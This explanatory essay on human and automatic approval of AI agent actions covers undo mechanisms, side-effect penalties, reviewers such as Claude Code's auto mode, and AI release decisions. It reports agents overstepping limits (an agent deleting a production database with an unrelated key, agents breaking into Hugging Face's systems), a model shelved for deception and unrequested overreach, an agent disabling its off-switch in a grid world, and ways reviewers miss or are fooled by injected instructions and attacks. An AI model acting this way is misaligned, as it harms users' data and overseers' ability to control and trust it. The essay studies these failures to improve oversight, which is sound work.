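PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent working in the company's test environment ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the live database. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent used an access key from an unrelated file and that the deletion took nine seconds.

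Crane alerted the cloud provider, Railway, within ten minutes. But PocketOS's recent backups had been in the same volume, and the newest usable one was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not say whether it could recover the data.

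Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway restored the deleted data, apparently in full, and quotes an announcement by Crane from April 27. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

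PocketOS therefore failed Waghmare and Sufi's second condition. A copy of the data existed, but only Railway could restore it. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, but the repair took about three days. The first customers were at the counter within a day, and restoring the data afterward could not recover that Saturday's business.

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev had lost the database of an online course platform in a similar way. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written as alexeyondata, he describes asking Claude Code to remove some duplicate resources. The agent proposed a command that deletes everything listed in a configuration file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical, so he didn't stop it. He hadn't noticed that the agent had replaced that file with an older one, which listed the live system.

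The command deleted 2.5 years of coursework along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get a faster response, he had bought a support plan that added about 10 percent to his cloud bill. He now keeps separate backups. Every night, software also restores the latest automatic backup to a new database and checks that it can be read. The nightly restore also shows how long a repair would take, which he would need to know for the time test.

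### Ways to build in an undo

Staging keeps changes provisional until somebody accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stages the changes agents make. When an agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the changed version and continues working. At the end, the user sees which files changed and either accepts or discards the changes. The agent cannot accept or discard them itself.

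The final review is still an approval gate, but the approver judges what happened to the files instead of guessing what a command will do. Staging also required fewer decisions on 112 routine file tasks, where Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user interactions with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often. Staging can't reverse the disclosure of a password to an agent, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. It also doesn't cover effects outside the staging area. *Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a similar system in which database writes and software installation bypassed staging.

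YoloFS saves a copy of everything, called a snapshot, after each command and shows the agent what changed. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and returned to an earlier snapshot. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job, so only the user's final review could have prevented it. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, and damage would be harder to spot in a large one.

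Restoring a snapshot can itself cause harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring an old version of a file erased a colleague's later work. Merging the two versions preserved that work if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

With a delayed effect, the system accepts a command but waits before making it final, as Railway now does for 48 hours. Canceling takes moments, so the time test depends almost entirely on whether someone notices before the delay runs out. Hiding the data immediately helps, because people then notice that it is missing while they can still get it back, though nobody may look during a long weekend.

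If an action has already taken effect, a compensating action may counteract it. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of this method in AI agents to the "saga" pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described for databases in 1987. Each step in a task has a matching counter-step, and if a later step fails, the software runs the counter-steps in reverse order. If an agent books a venue and pays a caterer but then can't hire a band, the software reclaims the caterer's payment and then cancels the venue, which may still keep a fee.

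Counter-steps can also go wrong. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a study in which leading agents repeated an action in 56 to 74 percent of trials where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. Repeating a refund would pay the customer twice, unless each request has a unique number that lets the receiving system ignore duplicates.

Finally, a gradual rollout limits how much there is to undo. Suppose the retailer deletes 400 of the 40,000 records and waits a week. About 90 of the 400 will belong to customers who bought something this year. Even if each has a 5 percent chance of complaining that week, the retailer has a 99 percent chance of hearing from at least one (1 − 0.95⁹⁰). But a gradual rollout, like reading a random sample of records, is much less likely to reveal a rare fault, such as the loss of the 300 valid warranties.

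### When every step looks reversible

A series of reversible steps can still produce a result that nobody can undo. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of opposite editing tasks, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merging it back together. A perfect model would reproduce the original. After one pair, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8 percent for similarity to the original. After ten pairs it scored 80.9 percent, and three leading models of the time lost about a quarter of the content on average.

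Most of the models edited Python code without loss, and newer models may do better on other documents. But the experiment shows why telling an agent to reverse its changes is less reliable than restoring a saved copy. Restoring a saved copy, however, also discards every good edit made since. An approver who compares each version only with the previous one may never see a large change, so it would help to compare it with last month's version as well.

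Dependence can build up just as gradually. Suppose the retailer lets an agent handle complaints. In the first month, the retailer could switch the agent off and have its twelve complaints staff take over the next morning. Two years later, ten of them have left, the records are in a format that only the agent's supplier uses, and hiring and training replacements would take six months. At each renewal, keeping the agent was cheaper than withdrawing it, so no single approval looked irreversible.

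The retailer could keep the records in a common format and have people handle complaints without the agent for one day a month. Like Grigorev's nightly test, this would show whether the change can still be reversed. It would also cost money every month, so it would be easy to cut when the retailer wants to save.

None of these methods helps with harm that nobody notices. In the 8 percent of Zhong and colleagues' cases where the affected user never found out, an attacker had typically been able to steal passwords or keys silently. If the share of unnoticed errors in the earlier cost example rises from 5 to 20 percent, the average cost per action rises from $6.90 to $21.60. But the retailer's repair bill falls from $1.90 to $1.60 per action, because it repairs fewer errors. If the retailer looked only at that bill, it would think the agent had improved.

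### The value of keeping options open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why an irreversible decision needs a higher expected benefit than a reversible one. They considered the development of natural areas. If people may learn more later, developing the land now takes away their chance to act on what they learn, and the expected benefit has to make up for that loss. This holds even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

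Suppose the port plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining $100 million and a 40 percent chance of losing $80 million. Approving it now is worth $28 million on average (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80). If the ministry waits a year for better cargo figures, it loses $10 million of any gain but learns whether the plan will work. It then builds only if it will, which is worth $54 million on average (0.6 × 90). Keeping the option open is therefore worth $26 million.

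Now suppose the ministry could abandon a failing plan after a year at a total cost of $10 million. Approving it now would be worth $56 million (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10), slightly more than waiting. An approver can therefore sometimes do better than approving or rejecting a plan by asking for a version that is easier to abandon. For example, the ministry might keep the small ports in working order until the large one has been shown to work.

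Waiting is valuable only if it brings useful information, and a year of cargo figures would resolve only some of the uncertainty about a ten-year plan. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while a hospital waits for more evidence about a treatment.

### Defining irreversible side effects

AI researchers have tried to give agents their own reason to keep options open by subtracting a penalty for side effects from the reward for a task. The simplest penalty depends on whether the agent could still return to an earlier state. But once the agent has broken one vase, that penalty is already at its maximum, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking a hundred more.

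Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that accounts for the size of the damage:

relative reachability penalty = average, over all possible states, of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability now)

Reachability is 1 for the current state, lower for states that take more steps to reach, and 0 for states the agent can never reach. The agent's behavior depends on the baseline, which is the situation used for comparison. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including a diner eating sushi. If it is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with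 doing nothing at that moment, and simulate what would follow to capture delayed effects.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the effect on the agent's ability to achieve other goals, which they call attainable utility:

attainable utility penalty = sum, over the other goals, of |value achievable after the action − value achievable after doing nothing|

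The absolute value means that gaining abilities also counts, so an agent is also penalized for disabling its off-switch to keep more options. The other goals could be random, and in small grid worlds, which are simulations made of a few squares, as few as five were enough for the agent to avoid a side effect such as pushing a crate into a corner. But the version that compared only the next step did disable its off-switch, because the shutdown would have come after that step.

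Both measures have deeper problems. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, for instance when an agent is driving on a highway. Comparing each action with doing nothing also removes the agent's reason to put things right afterwards, such as by closing a door so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. Where small actions have large, unpredictable effects, a strong penalty may stop the agent from doing anything useful. Some large effects are good, so the size of a change isn't enough to determine whether it is harmful.

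*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) adds that attainable utility preserves the agent's own options. An agent that helped close the small ports might remain as capable as before even though the fishing families had lost their living. These measures also need to observe the whole state of the environment, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that this limits them to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds.

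Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the idea to language-model agents. Several overseers, which may be smaller AI models, score each proposed action and a cautious alternative such as doing nothing. The more their scores differ between the two, the larger the penalty. After each action, the system adjusts the weight of the penalty:

new weight = old weight + step size × (observed loss − target loss)

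The agent therefore becomes more cautious after a harmful action and less cautious after a safe one. Overman and Bayati prove that, under their assumptions, the average loss settles at or below the target. In a coding test, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned, and violations stayed close to the target rate.

The method needs somebody to observe each loss, and it responds only after one has occurred. With a target of 1 percent, 10,000 actions could still include about 100 harmful ones. That may be acceptable when the harm is faulty code that a company can find and replace, but not when even one of the 100 actions could publish a model's weights or kill someone.

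## Rules and automatic reviewers in place of human approval

Few of an agent's actions are as dangerous as publishing a model's weights, so many designers propose that people set boundaries in advance, leave most actions to rules or an AI model, and approve only a few themselves. A standing rule specifies whether the agent may take a whole class of actions freely, only after asking, or never. An automatic reviewer is an AI model that approves or blocks actions in place of a person.

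*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes standing rules in a system for scientific computing. In the middle of its three settings, agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need approval each time they submit a computation, and to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that irreversible or wide-reaching actions should always need a person's authorization if a mistake would do more harm than the agent's record justifies risking.

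Ordinary software can apply some rules without AI. The retailer's database could reject every deletion that includes a customer who bought something this year. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested checks of this kind, which compare a proposed change with the current data before the change runs. In the 26 of 50 tasks where the checks applied, agents' success rate rose by 19.2 percentage points. But a fixed rule covers only the cases its author thought of, so the retailer's rule would not protect the 300 customers with warranties.

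People also write rules that are too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let commands run without an approval request, and that many of these rules let any code in a language such as Python run.

### How an automatic reviewer works

In Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, each action goes through three steps, with some exceptions:

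1. If one of the user's standing rules applies, the software allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.
2. If no rule applies, the software allows actions that only read data, and edits to files in the project folder.
3. The automatic reviewer decides on nearly everything else, including most commands to the operating system.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It leaves out the results because a file or web page might contain an attacker's instructions. But without the results, when an agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID or made it up.

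In a fast first pass, the model answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons in writing before judging the action again. In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, the first pass alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. The tests included only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate with both passes could be from under 10 to about 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

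By default, the reviewer blocks mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems and many other actions. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, users can lift most of these blocks by naming the exact action, but a general request such as "clean up the repo" is not enough. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an untrusted destination. To do that, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

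After a block, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. If the reviewer gives no usable answer, the action does not run.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer for actions that would reach outside the sandbox. Unlike Anthropic's, it also receives the results of the agent's commands (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). These results help it trace where a job number came from, but also expose it to any instructions hidden in them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes another design, in which the command runs provisionally and the reviewer judges a report of its effects.

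*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much work OpenAI's reviewer saves. Of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and the reviewer approved 713 of them. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

With the same reduction, the company whose 500 agents make 2,000 proposals an hour would send people about eight an hour, which would take 42 minutes to review carefully. All eight would be actions that the automatic reviewer had refused, so the human approver could correct wrong refusals but would never see the actions it had wrongly allowed. An "ask" rule avoids this problem by sending a whole class of actions to a person, whatever the automatic reviewer would have decided.

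### The record in real use

In August 2026, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, and the accounts had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

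These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they may not show which mode is safer. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all six. If they also flag 94 harmless manual sessions and 244 harmless auto mode sessions, serious harm appears in 6 percent of flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of flagged auto mode sessions, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

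Users could also choose their mode. If they kept manual approval for work on live systems, as Anthropic advises, the manual sessions had more potential for serious harm. But session length may have added to the risk in auto mode, where agents run for longer and have more chances to do damage.

Grading by a model could also favor auto mode, because the grader may overlook the same kinds of harm as the automatic reviewer. In auto mode, the reviewer has already blocked much of the harm that both can recognize, so the grader would miss a larger share of the remaining harm than in manual sessions, where the recognizable harm is still present. People could check this by grading a random sample of sessions themselves, but Anthropic reports no such check.

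The experiment with 1,053 testers, in which auto mode blocked far more planted commands than people did, does not have these weaknesses. Together, the two results make it likely that auto mode is safer than the way most people answer permission requests, but they don't show that it cuts serious harm by more than half. Anthropic and OpenAI have also tested their reviewers against deliberate attacks, and some attacks got past each company's reviewer.

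### Limits that nobody stated

An automatic reviewer can't enforce a limit it hasn't been given. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that colleagues' files are off limits. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 128 tasks with gaps of this kind. The reviewers in Claude Code, Qwen Code and Codex approved 54, 80 and 93 percent of the actions that went beyond the intended limits. For 132 of these 143 actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up stated the limit.

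Yang and colleagues then stated the limits in each request and resubmitted the same actions. The miss rate fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, depending on the product, and false alarms also fell. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an action outside those limits.

Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not remove the need for clear limits. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer many of the requests, and the software treats refusals as blocks. Stating the limits did not prevent every error either. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

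The tasks were ambiguous by design, and the added statements came from the answer key, so these are not miss rates for ordinary work. But they help explain how a reviewer can block most clearly dangerous commands and still let an agent delete a colleague's files. The user might have known whose files were off limits, and tests with obvious dangers don't measure that advantage of human approval.

The wording of a rule also affects how well a model enforces it. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 23 models on invented agent actions. Adding examples of what each rule did and did not cover raised every model's catch rate, by 5.5 to 26.1 points, and reduced false alarms for 21 of them. Beno works for a company that sells approval tools, but has released the data.

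### Yan's experiment with standing rules

Clear limits help only if somebody sets them. In August 2026, Yan tested whether 113 people without a professional software background would set limits. Each participant supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond the task, such as buying $12 travel insurance, reading bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

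One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| Design | Participants | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach requests approved |
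|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. The second difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited part of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the results were similar without those participants.

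The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules. Only 16 were "never" rules, and 10 were "allow" rules. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions were still sent to the participants for a decision, and they approved 133 of them.

This explains why the rules added little protection, but not why people with rules did worse than people without them, who also had to answer every overreach request. People with rules said yes more often, perhaps because they felt that their rules already protected them, although the experiment can't show this. The most cautious people may also have chosen "never", which left the less cautious to answer requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 40 percent in the table includes everything that "never" rules blocked.

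In this simulated day, every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and they approved 32 of 46 requests to read bank transactions or private messages. If everyone had chosen "never" for this category, the rules would have blocked 54 percent of all overreach, the same share as automatic review. But participants couldn't have known when they set their rules that every such action would be overreach, and it is hard to choose "never" for unknown future cases.

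Yan suggests showing people how many requests an "ask" rule is likely to produce, and using their past answers to propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a particular person. Participants felt about equally in control in all three designs, so people may also need evidence that their rules work.

### Why the two experiments disagree

In Yan's experiment, automatic review blocked slightly less overreach than people who judged every action, whereas Anthropic's reviewer did far better than people. The main difference is that Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action without asking, while Yan's referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. If Yan's reviewer had blocked every action it objected to, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required, including the ride to the airport.

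People also performed much better in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, and more than a third of those actions were overreach, so they had less time to get used to harmless requests. The stakes also differed. Someone who approves travel insurance may want it, so not every approval in Yan's experiment was a mistake.

An automatic reviewer therefore seems to protect people best when it can refuse an action without asking them. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions, which may be a weakness. The agent may be trying to do something harmful, and the user may be in a hurry. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. If so, most of these requests are harmless, and users may learn to approve them without much thought.

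### Detailed traces and stricter reviewers

Automatic reviewers can also fail by refusing too much. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five AI models to check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Half of the recommendations were correct, and the other half each broke one requirement. Some came with no record of how an assistant had chosen them, and others came with increasingly detailed accounts of how it had supposedly checked everything. The models could always see the reviews that exposed each error.

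The reviewers caught at least 99 percent of the errors however detailed the trace was, but longer traces made some of them refuse more correct work. The average false alarm rate rose from 39 to 60 percent, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 58 to 96 percent. The rates for two Claude models changed much less. Qwen3-Next-80B was also about as confident when it wrongly refused an answer as when it correctly accepted one, so its confidence did not help identify false alarms.

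The reviewers often couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labeling each review with the restaurant's name cut Qwen3-Next-80B's false alarm rate from 96 to 65 percent with the most elaborate trace. Chen and colleagues calculate that, without labels, a detailed trace is worth including only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The errors were easy to find, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trace could help an agent conceal errors that are harder to find. But the drop in false alarms does mean that a company should remeasure them whenever it changes what its reviewer receives.

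### The case for keeping people

Critics object that one AI model may miss the same problems as another. The chance that two reviewers both miss a harmful action is

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each misses 20 percent and ρ is 0.36, both miss about 9.8 percent. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, while halving both miss rates reduces it to 4.2 percent.

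*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a similar pattern when using the internal activity of 15 models to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. That share rose slightly with another method of reading the internal activity. A company therefore gains more from a second reviewer that is accurate than from one that merely comes from a different model family.

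People can have the same blind spots as automatic reviewers. Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so a hurried person adds little as a second check. A person who knows about unstated limits, such as whose files the AI shouldn't touch, could add much more.

Another objection is that nobody is accountable for a decision made by a model. People still write the rules and choose to rely on the reviewer, and a system can link each action to a user's account, as *PegasusAI Studio* does. But someone who approved a general rule months ago may not have foreseen that it would permit a particular deletion. Human approval solves this problem only if the approver understands the request and can refuse it.

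Somebody also has to check the reviewer. Checking a model is easier than checking a person in one respect, because a company can run hundreds of seeded tests on it overnight. But the tests have the same gaps as tests of people, and an update to the model can make the results out of date. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because that model's requests may look harmless. A company also has to control who can change the rules. According to Anthropic's guide, a developer's exception can override some of an organization's blocks, so an absolute ban belongs in a separate rule that the software applies before involving the reviewer.

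Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its testers caught few dangerous commands. Still, an engineer who approves one change a week to a system they know has time to read the change and a reason to care. Neither of Anthropic's comparisons measured how well such an engineer does, so the advice rests more on caution than on evidence.

Following it need not add much work if such changes are rare. The retailer could forbid any deletion that includes a recent customer, let an automatic reviewer handle changes that staff can restore from a backup, and keep the database administrator's approval for the monthly deletion list.

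## Sign-off on releasing AI systems, and who answers for an approval

If the retailer's administrator wrongly approves a deletion list, a backup may save the records. A company that wrongly approves the release of a new AI model is less able to reverse the mistake, since it can't undo what people have done with the model or recall weights that others have copied.

AI companies now decide in stages whether to continue training a model, whether to let their own staff use it, and whether to release it. The early stages matter because a model can do damage before any customer has it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also introduced an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model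 behaves as intended and can block its use inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards good results) on their most advanced models.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares the written rules of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current in early December. The OpenAI column describes its Preparedness Framework as of April 2025. Some of that column may be out of date, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming.

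| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | An internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names |
| Main evidence | Tests of the model, its safeguards, and a comparison of risks and benefits | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards |
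| Role of the board | Learns of the decision afterwards, but must approve in one special case | Can reverse the decision |

Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission, to approve the Risk Report when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision. Marginal risk is the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. The extra step makes sense because two companies could each use the other's dangerous model to justify releasing their own.

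The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Even if that is true, the new promise is harder to enforce, because Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions apply and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

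The reports also don't accompany every decision. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it determines that a model used only by its staff could pose significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Outsiders may therefore first read about those risks weeks after employees started using the model.

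### What the decision-makers see

Nobody can inspect a model the way an administrator inspects a list of records, so the evidence for approving a release is an argument built from tests. Engineers call the most rigorous form of this argument a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment missed by its tests is "very unlikely". It also lists reasons this could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

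The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and may share blind spots with the models under assessment. In a consensus report from Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify the oversight.

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra shows how much people still have to use their judgment after testing a model. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Further tests confirmed that it did. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them to take control of the computer the browser was running on.

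The case for release rested on the safeguards. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. As with seeded tests, finding no attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

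OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That conclusion can't be calculated from a 91.5 percent refusal rate. The company also relied on software that blocks misuse and stops unauthorized actions, and it attached conditions to its approval. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited number of organizations got the model first, and that only a small group of trusted testers got access to its strongest hacking abilities.

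### A model that did not pass

On September 28, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back.

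OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. So a release gate can stop a valuable product close to launch, and the reason can be how the model behaves as well as what criminals might do with it.

The case is much weaker evidence of how reliable the gate is. If OpenAI had stopped one dangerous model and released three others, the public would have seen the same refusal. The tests also caught deception the model displayed, and a model that hid its behavior better would have been more likely to pass.

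OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so it had new products to sell when it refused this model. Refusing a model would be harder if a competitor had just overtaken the company. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the newspaper had reported it, so it is difficult to know whether there have been other refusals.

### When the approver gains from a yes

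The people who approve releases at Anthropic and OpenAI work for companies that earn money from new models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that during the summer both companies were preparing for stock market listings. Their executives may sincerely care about safety and still find it easier to accept a reassuring test result than an alarming one.

A refusal doesn't always cost a company money, though. On November 30, shortly after Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The shares rose about 7 percent when the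 market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since rumors had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, among other measures, rather than leaving safety to such voluntary choices. One proposal is that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The difference suggests that a company may be willing to do much more if its competitors have to do the same.

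A company can also separate the people who assess risks from those who build and sell the model, but it controls that separation and can weaken it. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

External reviewers are more independent if the company can't easily reward or punish them. Anthropic's policy bars them from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. It also rules out organizations that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers.

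These are demanding rules, but Anthropic has to use such reviewers only if the trust asks or if the public version of a report on an extremely capable model omits important information. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, may do so after the executives have decided, and can't block a release. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). This may help them find problems earlier, but access alone doesn't let them stop anything.

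Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit can expose a careless process and pressure the company to improve it. But OpenAI launched three models in September 2026 alone, so a yearly audit would come too late for most releases.

Its value will also depend on what auditors examine. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review does not assess whether the company's decisions were right. An auditor doing such a review could confirm that the two required executives had approved a report without learning whether the model was safe.

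### What European law asks of an overseer

Most people who oversee AI at work have far less power than a chief executive. A recruiter might use software that ranks job applicants, or a bank clerk might use a system that scores loan applications. The European Union's AI Act classes many such systems as high-risk. Article 14 requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

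- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop

The article requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but not that they be able to resist it. A warning about the bias may not help, since urging people to pay attention didn't help in Mackworth's vigilance studies. A regulator could still argue that oversight isn't effective if people approve nearly everything, but the article sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

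The right to reverse an output also has practical limits. A recruiter who finds that the software wrongly rejected an applicant can put that person back on the list, but not if someone else has already taken the job.

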